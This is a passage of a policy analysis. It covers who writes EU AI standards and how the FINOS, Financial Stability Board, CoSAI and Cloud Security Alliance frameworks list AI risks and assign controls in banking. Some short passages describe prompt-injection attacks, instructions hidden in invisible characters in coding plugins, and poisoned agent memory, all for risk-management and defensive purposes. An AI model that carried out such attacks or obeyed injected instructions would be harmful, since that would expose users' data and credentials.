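Some of the people leading the drafting come from outside the large technology companies. Small Business Standards chairs the working group for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that a system complies). Many of the small firms it represents would buy models from the big providers and build on them, so they have good reason to want strong disclosure rules. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and groups such as 5Rights, which campaigns for children, and Equinet, a network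 of public equality bodies, are also active.

Each year the EU gives Small Business Standards about €1.65 million, ANEC €1.37 million, the environmental coalition ECOS €833,000 and ETUC €366,000. The grants cover all of their work on standards, of which AI is only a part. None of the four has a vote. According to the Commission, ECOS seems only to monitor the AI work. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC said that attending the meetings and collecting comments was a full-time job. Another nonprofit's expert waited nine months for access to the committee's documents.

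### The fight over ISO/IEC 42001

The clearest evidence about the text itself concerns quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring it. In December 2023 ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI. If JTC 21 had adopted this standard for Article 17, companies that already followed it would have saved a lot of work. AWS and Anthropic, for example, were both certified to it by January 2025.

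An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed hard for this. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European one.

Other experts objected that the standard did not fit the Act. As Hallensleben explained, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The two texts also use the word "risk" differently. In ISO's usage, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which for a company include profit. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a lender whose model wrongly rejects older applicants could record the problem as a possible fine and accept it if a fix would cost more. Under the Act, the lender has to reduce the risk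 to the applicants.

The attempt to adopt the whole international standard failed. JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and keep only the parts that fitted. The Commission separately assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing fundamental differences in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

It still set the committee back more than a year. Some interviewees suspected companies of causing delays to keep the work at the international level. That is possible, but Simcoe's research on internet standards suggests that high commercial stakes can slow a committee without any such plan. The Commission's assessment confirms that the standard was a poor fit, but the account of who pushed for it relies on an anonymous source.

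ISO had adopted the definition of risk for risk management in general by 2009, years before SC 42 existed, so AI companies did not invent it either. ISO expects its committees to use the definition, and according to the same expert, nobody in SC 42 challenged it until the European work began. This may show why a committee's membership matters better than any story about lobbying. The definition suited the organisations taking part, and hardly anyone there represented people such as rejected borrowers.

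Other international texts may have had more success. In late 2024 the committee's progress chart listed more than a third of the standards in development as highly or very highly similar to ISO and IEC standards. The chart named an editor for seven of the international texts, and six of these editors worked for companies, including two at Microsoft and one at IBM. The expert on both committees also said that lobbying had often reduced ISO and IEC standards to recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. Only requirements can support a presumption of conformity, so JTC 21 has to add its own. The finished standards will be a better guide to how strict those requirements are than the editors' names.

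The Commission has checked the drafts once, in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all of them against an agreed checklist. For instance, requirements had to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different testers had to be able to reproduce the tests. The officials found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. A company that wants freedom to interpret its duties might welcome vague requirements, but a committee that is short of time or cannot agree will write them too. The Commission described the problems only in general terms, so outsiders cannot trace a weak passage to whoever proposed it.

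The review was valuable because people with no products to sell read the drafts while the experts could still change them. The Commission also avoided a second conflict of interest. It had used the consultancy EY to assess earlier standards, but EY works for technology companies and has people on JTC 21. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards and has kept the job in-house.

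Shrishak doubts that even a well-drafted standard will be enough. If it prescribes steps for finding and correcting bias, he argues, a company can complete every step and still sell a system that discriminates. Any standard that regulates processes has this limit, whoever writes it, though it suits companies that would rather document their efforts than guarantee a result.

### The Ombudsman's decision

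In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. It also asked for a better balance of interests on the committee, and based its requests on the rules the Commission applies to its own expert groups. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September with a letter about transparency, inclusiveness and accountability.

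The European Commission answered that the *Public.Resource.Org* ruling covers only standards the Commission has already cited. It argued that drafts and minutes have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose members sell the finished standards. This is a reasonable reading of the ruling, but it gives the public a right to read the text only after the wording is settled. People can comment earlier, during the public comment round, but they will not learn who proposed which passage.

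The Commission also rejected the comparison with expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It said that applying such a rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that make AI systems, along with their expertise. That is a good reason to let people with a conflict take part, but a poor reason to withhold their employers' names, since the French, British and Dutch standards bodies already publish who takes part in their AI committees and companies still join.

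In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter of 30 April, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but considered the transparency questions still open. She noted that the Court had taken no position on disclosing minutes or lists of participants, and asked for a meeting to find out what legal means the Commission had to demand more openness.

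Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and the standards undergo a meaningful review before it approves them. She also noted the Commission's efforts to bring in more civil society groups. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and suggested ways to do so. Her office announced the outcome in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

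The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions, and the Ombudsman has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations. The Ombudsman also cleared the Commission without settling which membership count is more accurate or whether any company weakened a draft.

EU legislators may get another chance to deal with the secrecy. The Commission has proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The European Parliament and national governments could use the new regulation to require every expert who drafts a harmonised standard to name their employer and, if they are consultants, the client paying them.

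## Which risks are named and which are left out

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 was about what counts as a risk, and to whom. The same question comes up whenever someone writes a risk catalogue, the list of risks that a framework's users are expected to manage. Banks choose controls to match the risks on the list, so they may never adopt a control for a risk that isn't listed.

FINOS (2026) released version 3 of its AI Governance Framework on 26 October 2026, which lists 24 risks (11 operational, 10 security and 3 regulatory). If providers had kept their own failings out of the framework, the list should have visible gaps where those risks belong.

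### How a risk gets into a catalogue

Whoever writes a risk catalogue first decides what it is for. FINOS describes its framework as support for adopting, developing and running generative AI, and suggests that users pick out the risks that matter for "a given use case", meaning one particular job for the AI, such as answering customers' questions.

Assessing each use of an AI model separately makes it hard to include risks that arise from several uses combined. A bank might use the same provider's model for its customer chatbot, fraud alerts and loan summaries. Each project team could reasonably conclude that it would cope with an outage, but no team would have to ask what happens if all three systems stop at once.

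The choice of risks also depends on the examples the writers have in mind. Several FINOS entries are based on a chatbot that looks things up in the bank's documents before it answers, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. The catalogue therefore has an entry on leaks from vector stores, the databases that such chatbots search. Another seven entries concern AI agents, which can take actions such as making a payment. None of these were in the first version of the framework.

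Security specialists usually start with a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. This method can produce very thorough entries. In its entry on plugins for AI coding tools, for example, FINOS explains how an attacker could hide instructions in invisible characters, steal passwords with a bundled script and infect a project in a way that also compromises other developers' tools. But a threat model is unlikely to include the risk that a provider will raise its prices or stop supporting a model, because neither involves an attacker.

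Authors also borrow from earlier lists. Six of the ten FINOS security entries link to material from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, or MITRE, a research organisation that catalogues attack techniques. The Financial Stability Board recommends both as sources on AI cyber risks. Borrowing saves work and makes frameworks easier to compare, but the new list can repeat any gap in the older one.

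Some of the borrowed material comes from providers. The FINOS entry on vector stores links to guides by OpenAI and AWS, and the entry on misaligned answers links to pages by AWS, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Other entries link to the handbook that American bank examiners use. The entry on outages cites the examiners' guidance on suppliers' resilience, so a regulator's concern about providers also entered the catalogue through borrowed material. The links show which sources an entry's writers thought worth reading, but they don't identify the writers.

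Finally, someone has to propose the entry, and people tend to propose problems that they have met in their own work.

### Why a guide for one firm misses shared risks

Concentration risk is the danger that many firms will fail together because they depend on the same few providers. It can be missing from a catalogue of risks even if nobody removed it, because each firm sees it as an ordinary outage.

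Suppose each of 100 banks faces a 1% chance a year that its AI provider will fail for a day. If every bank has a different provider and the failures are unrelated, about one bank a year loses its AI while the other 99 carry on. If all 100 banks share one provider, the average is still one bank a year, but the failures come together, with all 100 banks losing their AI on the same day about once a century.

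Each bank's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a bank-by-bank assessment would score them equally. The shared failure is much worse for the public, since customers cannot turn to another bank and payments between banks may stop. It is also worse for the banks, because a backup provider that could easily take on one bank might not be able to take on 100 at once.

Even a bank that noticed the problem would have little reason to solve it alone. It would pay the whole cost of moving to a smaller provider, while most of the benefit would go to the other 99 banks and their customers.

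MSP Advisory's *Response to Consultation* (2026) describes a similar problem with safety checks. Banks increasingly use one AI model to check another's work. Suppose a checking model misses a certain kind of error 5% of the time. Three banks with unrelated checkers would all miss the error about once in 8,000 cases, but three banks with the same checker could all miss it once in 20. MSP Advisory calls this "correlated control failure" and asked the Financial Stability Board to add it to its list of risks.

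The Board's draft recommended AI tools for overseeing other AI in several places and stated that a few companies supply most of the underlying models, but it did not discuss the risk of many firms sharing the same checker. The FINOS catalogue has no entry on shared checkers either. The omission seems more likely to be an oversight than deliberate, since a bank validating its own system doesn't need to know which checker its competitors use, though a provider that sells checking tools might prefer to avoid the subject.

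### What the 24 FINOS risks cover

The table sorts the FINOS risks by where their main cause arises. It also counts the entries in which FINOS describes customers or other individuals losing money, privacy or fair treatment.

| Main cause | Risks | With harm to individuals | What they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or its model | 7 | 2 | Leaks through a hosted model, invented answers, model changes, inconsistent answers, outages, unexplained decisions, copyright |
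| Deployer | 8 | 6 | Leaks from vector stores, misaligned answers, bias, use beyond the intended purpose, poor or outdated data, reputational damage, regulatory breaches, agents exceeding their authority |
| Outside attacker | 9 | 7 | Tampering with the model, poisoned data, prompt injection, misuse of an agent's tools, compromised tool servers, poisoned agent memory, attacks spreading between agents, stolen credentials, malicious plugins |

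Some of these classifications are debatable. Invented, inconsistent and unexplained answers come from the way language models work, and no provider knows how to eliminate them. Leaving out those three would reduce the provider group from seven risks to four. But tampering with a model can happen inside the provider's systems, and outdated training data may also be the provider's fault. Adding these two to the original seven would bring the group to nine.

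The FINOS catalogue includes several risks that a provider might have preferred to leave out. In the entry on model changes, FINOS warns of "silent model updates" that can invalidate a bank's earlier tests. It adds that a bank relying on the provider's own evaluation "places the burden of behavioural consistency entirely on that provider". In the entry on outages, FINOS blames "immature" service providers and points out that a service guarantee may not cover a bank's business losses. In the entry on tampering, it explains that a compromised model can harm the provider's customers "even if they have robust controls in their own environments".

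These entries are strong evidence that providers did not simply suppress embarrassing risks. A provider with enough influence to do so would surely have removed the risk of silent updates first, since bank associations often complain about them.

#### Who suffers the harm

All 24 entries describe harm to the bank, and 15 also describe harm to individuals. For example, a model could invent a bankruptcy record that leads the bank to deny someone a loan, or a manipulated agent could redirect a customer's payment to a thief.

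Only two of the seven provider risks include this kind of harm. The entry on outages covers business continuity and lost revenue but not the customer who cannot get help with a frozen card. The entry on model changes mentions possible new biases, but it mostly covers testing, audits and software that stops working. With so few entries, the difference may only reflect who wrote which ones. It could still matter, because a bank may give a risk low priority if the entry describes only inconvenience to the bank.

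Even when FINOS mentions customers, it often treats their losses from the bank's point of view. Its list of the implications of bias starts with regulatory penalties and reputational damage, followed by customer detriment. Reputational damage also has its own entry, which lists discriminatory loan denials as a possible cause. This is normal in a document for risk managers, and a bank that fears a scandal may well treat its customers better, though this works less well when customers are unlikely to find out they were harmed.

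Apart from some forms of discrimination, the catalogue covers AI that malfunctions, gets attacked or does the wrong job. It has no entry for AI that works as the bank wants but leaves the customer worse off, an omission that suits banks more than model providers. An example would be a system that is very good at selling loans to people who can't afford them.

No entry is mainly about harm to people outside the bank and its customers. Some examples involve such harm, including a false news summary that briefly lowers another company's share price and biased lending that perpetuates wealth gaps. In the entry on attacks that spread between agents, FINOS uses "systemic failures" to mean failures across agents and business processes within a single firm.

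#### Dependence and price

The word "concentration" appears in only one entry, on Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, where FINOS warns against "over-reliance on single MCP servers" without a backup. The entry on outages comes closer to the larger problem. It describes banks whose systems work with only one proprietary provider and can't switch when it fails, but like the MCP entry, it is about an individual bank's backup plan.

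FINOS covers unexpectedly high bills under the name "denial of wallet". The causes it gives are overlong prompts, badly controlled scripts and attacks, all of which raise the bank's usage. It does not discuss price increases, which the provider controls and which would raise the bill even if the bank's usage stayed the same. This omission may simply reflect the readers FINOS had in mind, since an engineer can fix a runaway script but has no control over the provider's prices.

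### How the Financial Stability Board's list differs

Financial authorities wrote the other list. In its June 2026 consultation report, the Financial Stability Board sorts AI risks into nine groups:

- governance
- data
- explainability
- performance
- human oversight
- cyber security and technology
- third-party dependence and concentration
- consumer protection
- AI agents

The third-party risks include poor performance, lack of transparency, misuse of data, service disruption and concentration. The Financial Stability Board states that the supply of cloud infrastructure, hardware and foundation models is often highly concentrated, and that some suppliers control several layers of the supply chain. It adds that banks using the same models or data may act alike. For example, if many of their systems sell the same assets in a crisis, they could deepen the fall in prices.

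The Board listed concentration as a risk even though it drew on input from financial institutions and their technology vendors. But it made the final choices itself, and its job is to watch over the whole financial system.

The table compares the FINOS entries with the risk section of the Board's June draft. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) reported in October that the Board had released its guidance, again with 12 practices. Details of the risk list may have changed between the draft and the release.

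| Subject | FINOS risk entries | Financial Stability Board's risk section |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes without notice | Separate entry | Included |
| Provider outages | Separate entry | Included |
| Many firms relying on a few providers | Not included | Included |
| Lock-in | Brief mention under outages | Not included, but a later practice covers exit plans |
| Provider's power to raise prices | Not included | Not included |
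| Undisclosed training data | Brief mention of unknown model origins | Included |
| Late notice of a provider's incident | Not included | Not included |
| Harm to the bank's customers | In many entries | Separate group |
| Harm to financial markets | In passing | Included |

The Financial Stability Board's list of risks is broader than the FINOS catalogue but less detailed. FINOS spends thousands of words on how attackers could misuse agents and plugins. It also has an entry on copyright, which the Board's risk section does not cover. A developer would get more practical help from FINOS, while a bank's directors would learn more from the Board about the consequences of depending on the same supplier as everyone else.

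Both lists leave out pricing power and late notice of incidents. If notice is late, a bank may keep sending customer data to a service for weeks after attackers have broken into it. The Financial Stability Board's report does mention, outside its list, that some providers are legally required to report incidents. Provider pressure is hard to blame for gaps that appear in both documents, because providers had much less control over the Board's text. The authors may have seen prices and notice periods as matters for contract negotiators.

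Standards can cover a wider range of risks even when industry comments heavily on them. In July 2024 NIST published a Generative AI Profile, a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, that lists 12 risks. They include environmental impacts and false information spread on a large scale, which mostly affect people who have no contract with the provider or the deployer. NIST also recognised risks beyond a single organisation, such as failures that could follow if many lenders or employers relied on the same model. However, it was writing for a much broader audience than banks.

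#### A list of banks' own complaints

The bank associations' answers to the Financial Stability Board give a rough list of deployers' worries. FINOS has a full entry on unannounced model updates and touches on testing, model origins and switching. It has no entry on bargaining power or on suppliers that add AI to software a bank already uses. The second omission is surprising because providers could hardly object to such an entry more than to the one on unannounced updates.

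Which banks take part may best explain the gap. Community banks, which complained about AI arriving in their core banking software, are the least likely to have staff working on a FINOS project. Large banks build more of their own systems, and the FINOS catalogue is strongest on the problems of building and running AI. Involving more small banks might therefore fill the gap faster than limits on providers would.

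### Risks whose harm falls on others

Better Markets offers a different explanation for missing risks. It called the Financial Stability Board's list comprehensive for an individual institution, but argued that several other risks were absent or understated. With each of them, a bank has "limited private incentive to manage because the harm falls largely on others". It gave five examples:

- AI systems at many firms buying or selling together
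- discrimination against borrowers and other consumers
- instant approval of credit that people cannot afford
- small banks losing ground to large ones with more data and computing power
- wider economic effects, such as higher electricity bills because of data centres

A bank loses money if its chatbot reveals trade secrets, so it will want to prevent that even without a rule. But the bank may make money, at least for a while, from loans that are too easy to get, and borrowers suffer most of the harm.

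The evidence is stronger for some examples than for others. On discrimination, Better Markets describes a large AI lending platform where an independent monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants. It says the platform declined to adopt an available model that was less discriminatory. On this account, the company knew about the problem and could have reduced it, so better information alone would not have been enough.

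The evidence on markets is weaker. Better Markets points to the October 2025 cryptocurrency crash, when forced sales reached about $19.3 billion and wiped out some 1.6 million accounts within an hour. The crash shows how quickly automated selling can spread, but not that the traders were using similar AI models. Simple rules to sell when a price falls below a set level can also cause a crash.

Some of the five risks are also better described as understated than absent. The Financial Stability Board included herding and discriminatory outcomes, so the disagreement over those two is about priority. Its risk section omits competition between large and small banks and the cost of electricity. But a bank can do little about electricity prices, and Better Markets accepts that the Board's practices could not resolve such effects.

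The argument does not explain every gap in the FINOS catalogue. Price increases, lock-in and late notice of incidents hurt the bank itself, so it has reason to care about them. If those risks are missing because of someone's interests, the provider's interests are the more obvious explanation.

#### Agreement on concentration

An industry group made much the same point about concentration as the campaigners. In its *Response to Consultation* (2026), the Cyber Risk Institute asks regulators to treat concentration as "a shared stability concern that requires coordinated, system-wide oversight", as well as a problem between one firm and its vendor. The institute works with financial firms, so the request comes from the deployers' side.

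The Cyber Risk Institute accepted that the Board's report was for individual institutions and asked the Board to consider studying the whole system in its separate work. Better Markets, by contrast, wanted the Board to state in the report itself that practices at individual firms are not enough, and wanted supervisors to track which models and strategies the industry relies on.

Banks stand to gain from this view because, if concentration is a problem for the whole system, an examiner has less reason to criticise one bank for using the same cloud as its rivals. But the view is also correct, since none of the 100 banks in the example could have reduced the shared risk much on its own.

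The larger bank associations seemed comfortable with a list of risks that includes concentration. GFMA broadly agreed with the Board's account of the benefits and risks, and the Institute of International Finance called it "fair and balanced". Both welcomed the Board's statement that failing to adopt AI can itself create risks. Providers have an interest in having that risk listed, because the remedy is to buy more AI. But Better Markets also praised the statement, and it is plausible for fraud detection, where criminals may have newer tools than the bank.

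The Financial Stability Board has raised the risk of shared failures in a letter as well as in its guidance for banks. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote to finance ministers and central bank governors, calling on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". A risk missing from one document may therefore be getting attention elsewhere, but the developers and risk staff who use the FINOS catalogue do not usually read letters to finance ministers.

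### Why these risks are missing

Provider influence is a poor explanation for why the FINOS catalogue omits provider concentration. In its July 2026 reply to the Financial Stability Board, FINOS agreed with the Board's finding on third-party dependence and provider concentration. If FINOS were trying to hide the subject, it would have had no need to mention it. Banks and consultancies also led the work on the first version of the framework, and banks gain little from hiding their dependence on cloud companies.

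Yet version 3 came out three months after that reply, still without an entry on concentration. The catalogue risks FINOS cited in its reply all concerned AI agents, and for concentration it pointed to Common Cloud Controls. Common requirements may make it easier to switch clouds, but all the banks could meet them on the same cloud and still fail at the same time.

The guide's narrow purpose best explains this evidence. FINOS wrote it for building and running AI systems one use case at a time, so concentration risk doesn't naturally belong in it. That purpose would also explain why the guide has no entry on shared checkers.

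But the choice of a document's purpose can serve someone's interest. If a guide covered only single systems from the start, a provider that wanted to avoid a discussion of concentration would not have to argue against it. This is unlikely to have happened at FINOS, given who led the first version. In a group where a provider wrote the first draft, the scope statement would deserve more suspicion than any individual entry.

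The catalogue's narrow purpose is a less convincing reason for leaving out lock-in, prices and late notice of incidents, because all three can affect a single bank with a single AI system. Providers may have discouraged these entries, or the contributors may have been mostly engineers and security specialists, who leave contracts to other departments. Both explanations predict the same catalogue, so readers cannot tell from the finished text which is correct.

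The way FINOS treats customers probably reflects deployers' interests more than providers'. Even if every provider left FINOS, bank staff writing for other bank staff would still naturally describe a discriminatory model in terms of penalties and bad publicity, and they would still be unlikely to propose an entry on profitable products that harm the people who buy them.

#### What the draft histories could show

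FINOS's public edit log could settle some of these questions. The most useful evidence would be a rejected proposal, such as one to add an entry on lock-in. If a maintainer employed by a bank had rejected it as out of scope, that would support the narrow-purpose explanation. If provider employees had argued against it while bank employees wanted it, the case for provider influence would be much stronger.

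The entries in the FINOS catalogue run from 1 to 30, but numbers 3, 11, 12, 13, 15 and 21 are missing. Projects often merge or drop entries when tidying up, so the gaps alone don't indicate wrongdoing. The log should show what any removed entries covered, who removed them and whether their contents went into other entries.

Researchers could also compare the wording of the provider risks over time. Version 1.0 is a useful baseline because Microsoft had only just joined the Governing Board when it came out. If the warnings about silent updates and immature providers have since become milder, the log would show whose edits softened them. If they have stayed the same or become sharper, that would be further evidence against provider control.

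The Financial Stability Board's process allows a different test, because its June draft and most of the responses are public. Researchers could compare them with the guidance released in October to see whether the Board added risks that Better Markets, MSP Advisory or the Cyber Risk Institute asked for, and whether it dropped or softened any that industry groups disliked. A change that matches a request would not prove that the request caused it, especially if several groups asked for the same thing.

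If nobody ever proposed an entry on price increases or late notice, the draft history won't show why such an entry is missing. Researchers could instead ask risk and purchasing staff at large and small banks to list their recent problems with AI suppliers before showing them any catalogue, then compare the answers with the FINOS entries. If purchasing staff often complained about price increases but engineers did not, that would suggest FINOS had recruited too narrow a range of contributors.

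## Which controls fall on deployers

A risk catalogue can state a provider's failings plainly and still leave the customer to deal with them. For example, FINOS warns banks about silent model updates, but the warning does not oblige anyone to announce an update. Who must do so depends on which party the framework names as the control owner, the party that must carry out a control.

### How a framework assigns a control

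Naming a control's owner is the clearest way to assign it. The Coalition for Secure AI's (CoSAI's) *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) follows the principle that every activity should have exactly one accountable party.

Many frameworks assign controls just by addressing one audience. FINOS writes for financial institutions, so an instruction with no named owner falls on the institution that reads it. FINOS may never have discussed whether someone else could do the job more cheaply.

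How strictly a control binds deployers also depends on its wording. Internet standards follow a 1997 convention in which "must" marks an absolute requirement, "should" allows exceptions for good reasons, and "may" leaves the choice open. AI frameworks often use the same words without defining them. FINOS tells banks to seek rights to understand how a supplier's model works, but only "to the extent feasible and permissible". If the supplier refuses, the bank has still complied, even though it has learned nothing more about the model.

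Guidance can also omit who is responsible for a control. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, tells auditors that AI customers "should be notified of vulnerabilities in AI services they rely on" but does not specify who should notify them. The auditor then checks whether the customer's own security software collects reports of AI threats. If no warning comes, the gap will show up in the customer's audit.

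Some controls require customers to ask providers to do something, rather than requiring it of providers directly. Under the same guidelines, auditors check whether a customer requires its suppliers to document what their AI agents can do. This has some value, since a provider that gets the same request from hundreds of customers has a reason to prepare one good answer. But a small bank may have no other supplier to turn to if the provider refuses.

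### What Microsoft, Amazon and Google leave to the customer

Shared responsibility models come from ordinary cloud computing, where the provider secures its data centres and the customer secures what it puts in them. In the AI versions too, the more of a system the customer builds, the more of it the customer has to secure.

Microsoft divides AI duties between itself and its customers according to three kinds of service. A customer can buy a finished product such as Copilot, build its own application on a model that Microsoft hosts, or run its own model on Microsoft's machines. In the second case, Microsoft builds many controls into the platform, and the customer secures its application and the way people use it.

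Amazon sorts AI projects into five "scopes", from a public chatbot to a model that the customer trains from scratch. The first two differ in their contract terms. In Scope 1, the customer's staff use an application on the same terms as the public, even if they pay for it. In Scope 2, the customer's organisation has its own agreement with the provider.

| What the deployer uses | Microsoft's category | Amazon's scope | What the deployer has to secure |
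|---|---|---|---|
| A finished application | Software as a service | 1 or 2 | Staff access, the data they enter, how they use the answers |
| Its own application on a hosted model | Platform as a service | 3, or 4 if it fine-tunes the model | All of the above, plus the application, its instructions and its data connections |
| Its own model on rented machines | Infrastructure as a service | 5 | All of the above, plus the model and its training data |

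Google Cloud calls its approach "shared fate". It argues that a strict division of responsibility leaves customers to struggle alone with their side, so it also offers secure default settings, tested designs and a route to cyber insurance. This help is useful, but it doesn't move any duties to Google, and a bank that misconfigures its chatbot still has to fix it. Google's Secure AI Framework sorts AI controls by whether model creators or model consumers can carry them out.

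Much of this division is sensible. A provider can't decide which of a bank's employees should see customers' account balances. But buyers may expect a fully managed service to cover more than it does. Barking Iguana, a software developer's blog, points out that a customer of such a service can still be responsible for every application-level control, because the customer chooses what goes into the prompt and who may use the system.

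The models also divide a system into components, but some problems affect more than one. For example, an update to the provider's AI model can disrupt the bank's application. Even if both sides have secured their own components as the diagram requires, the bank may not learn about the update until its customers complain.

### How CoSAI divides responsibility for an attack

CoSAI's framework started from the providers' work. An early proposal, *Shared Responsibility Model for AI*, listed adopting Microsoft's Azure model as an alternative to writing a new one. Three of the finished framework's five layers (usage, application and platform) match the layers in Microsoft's model. CoSAI added the other two, for information and the model supply chain.

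The supply chain layer helps customers because it separates the company that trained the model from the company that hosts it. CoSAI gives the example of a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in text that a chatbot reads. The attack gets past the chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a database. CoSAI holds four parties accountable:

- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to such attacks and for documenting known weaknesses.
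- The platform provider answers for keeping the damage from spreading to other systems.
- The application developer answers for checking inputs and limiting the data that the chatbot can reach.
- The deployer answers for classifying its data, deciding what the chatbot may use and having a plan for incidents.

A bank that builds its own chatbot is both application developer and deployer, so it has two of the four shares. These include the most effective safeguard, which is limiting the chatbot's access to personal data, since it can't leak data it can't access. This division seems fair because no model provider can yet promise a model that resists every injection attack.

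Providers held four of the six founding seats on CoSAI's governing board, which approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework still includes the model provider and does not describe prompt injection as a configuration mistake by the customer, which is evidence against simple capture by the providers. But accountability places little burden on the model provider, because the framework does not require it to compensate anyone, and CoSAI says the compliance controls mentioned in the framework are illustrations, not requirements.

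The framework is less helpful on model updates. CoSAI warns that without clear assignments, healthcare organisations can't determine "who validates model changes". Its list of duties for model providers includes publishing information about versions and vulnerabilities, but sets no notice period. A provider could meet the duty as written by publishing a note on the day of the change.

### The AI Controls Matrix

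The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) divides the work among five roles: model provider, cloud provider, application provider, AI customer, and "orchestrated service provider", a company that runs a platform for connecting and managing models. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) reports that the current version has 247 controls in 18 domains. The matrix's spreadsheet marks who owns each control. According to Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, some belong to the model provider, some to the customer, and some are shared by several parties.

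Counting the controls each party owns would be a poor way to measure who bears the risks of AI, because most of the 247 controls concern ordinary security and only 13 are in the model security domain. Bregkou compared the matrix with AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and found no counterpart for 97 controls, because AIUC-1 leaves subjects such as physical security and staff devices to other standards. A count would give a lock on a data centre door the same weight as a duty to disclose a model's weaknesses. Labelling a control "shared" also doesn't specify what each party has to do.

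The Cloud Security Alliance sets out each role's responsibilities in separate guidelines. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) begin with six controls on auditing and two on application security. In all eight, the customer's task includes evaluating a provider or reviewing its evidence. The table compares the customer instructions for three of these controls with the instructions for auditors.

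| Control | Providers' task | Customer's task | What the customer's auditor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent assessment every year | Hire independent assessors and report the findings | Review the provider's assessment | Whether the customer also has its own use of AI assessed |
| Fixing audit findings | Rank the problems, fix them and test the fixes | Track the provider's critical fixes and confirm that they work for the customer | Whether suppliers have to prove that they fixed the problem |
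| Basic security requirements | Set and maintain requirements for their own systems | Set criteria for judging providers | Whether the customer's settings match the provider's recommendations |

The guidelines for customers and the guidelines for auditors differ on annual assessments. The only step specific to customers is to review the provider's assessment, but auditors have to confirm that the customer does not rely solely on provider audits. A customer that followed only its own guidelines would therefore fail the audit. The control itself requires independent assessments at least once a year, which supports the auditors' version.

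The customer also needs to see the provider's report. The guidelines tell providers to share their findings with "relevant stakeholders including senior management and compliance teams". That could include customers, but a provider could reasonably take it to mean its own staff. The matrix has a domain on supply chain transparency, which includes a list of a service's components, so customers may get some of the information that way. The Alliance also publishes a questionnaire, now with 320 questions, that a provider can answer once for all its customers.

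The auditors' checks on basic security give providers another kind of influence. Auditors compare a customer's settings with "the provider's recommended secure configuration" and check that the customer's policies for hosted AI incorporate the provider's guidelines and shared responsibility model. An auditor can therefore hold a bank to a division of duties that Microsoft wrote alone, even if no Microsoft employee proposed any of the standard's text. Following a provider's advice is usually good practice, but here the advice also covers which duties belong to the provider.

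Auditors ask whether the customer reviews new model versions and can return to an old one. Both questions are reasonable for a customer such as a bank, but it can return to an old version only if the provider keeps that version running. The older Cloud Controls Matrix, which the AI matrix incorporates, includes a control that limits changes to a customer's own environment to those the customer has authorised. That control probably doesn't cover a new version of a model shared by thousands of customers.

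Even in its role descriptions, the Alliance describes each of the other four roles as responsible for putting controls in place, but says only that the model provider "develops, trains, and distributes" models. This difference may be unintentional, because model providers have their own detailed guidelines, including the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026).

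Bregkou credits the matrix to the Alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and wider research community. Precize, which sells AI security products, says in *Cloud Security Alliance’s brand-new AI Controls Matrix (AICM v1.0)* that it was a named contributor to the first version. When the Alliance launched its AI Safety Initiative in December 2023, its partners included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. These companies had a clear interest in the matrix, but their partnership does not show that they chose who owns each control.

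### What the FINOS mitigations ask of banks

FINOS pairs its risk catalogue with a list of controls, which it calls mitigations. Version 3 has 17 that aim to prevent problems and others that aim to detect them. The table covers nine of the preventative controls. FINOS addresses all nine to the bank, but the table's proportions may not hold for the whole list.

| Mitigation | What the bank has to do | Can it act without the provider's cooperation? |
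|---|---|---|
| Filtering internal data | Remove sensitive material before the AI reads it | Yes |
| Filtering questions and answers | Block attacks and leaks | Yes |
| Acceptance testing | Test the finished system before using it | Yes |
| Access control | Limit which people and systems can reach data | Yes |
| Data quality and classification | Check data and label how sensitive it is | Partly: it can check its own data but not the provider's training data |
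| Service quality | Manage traffic and keep backup capacity | Partly: it can limit its own traffic but not expand the provider's capacity |
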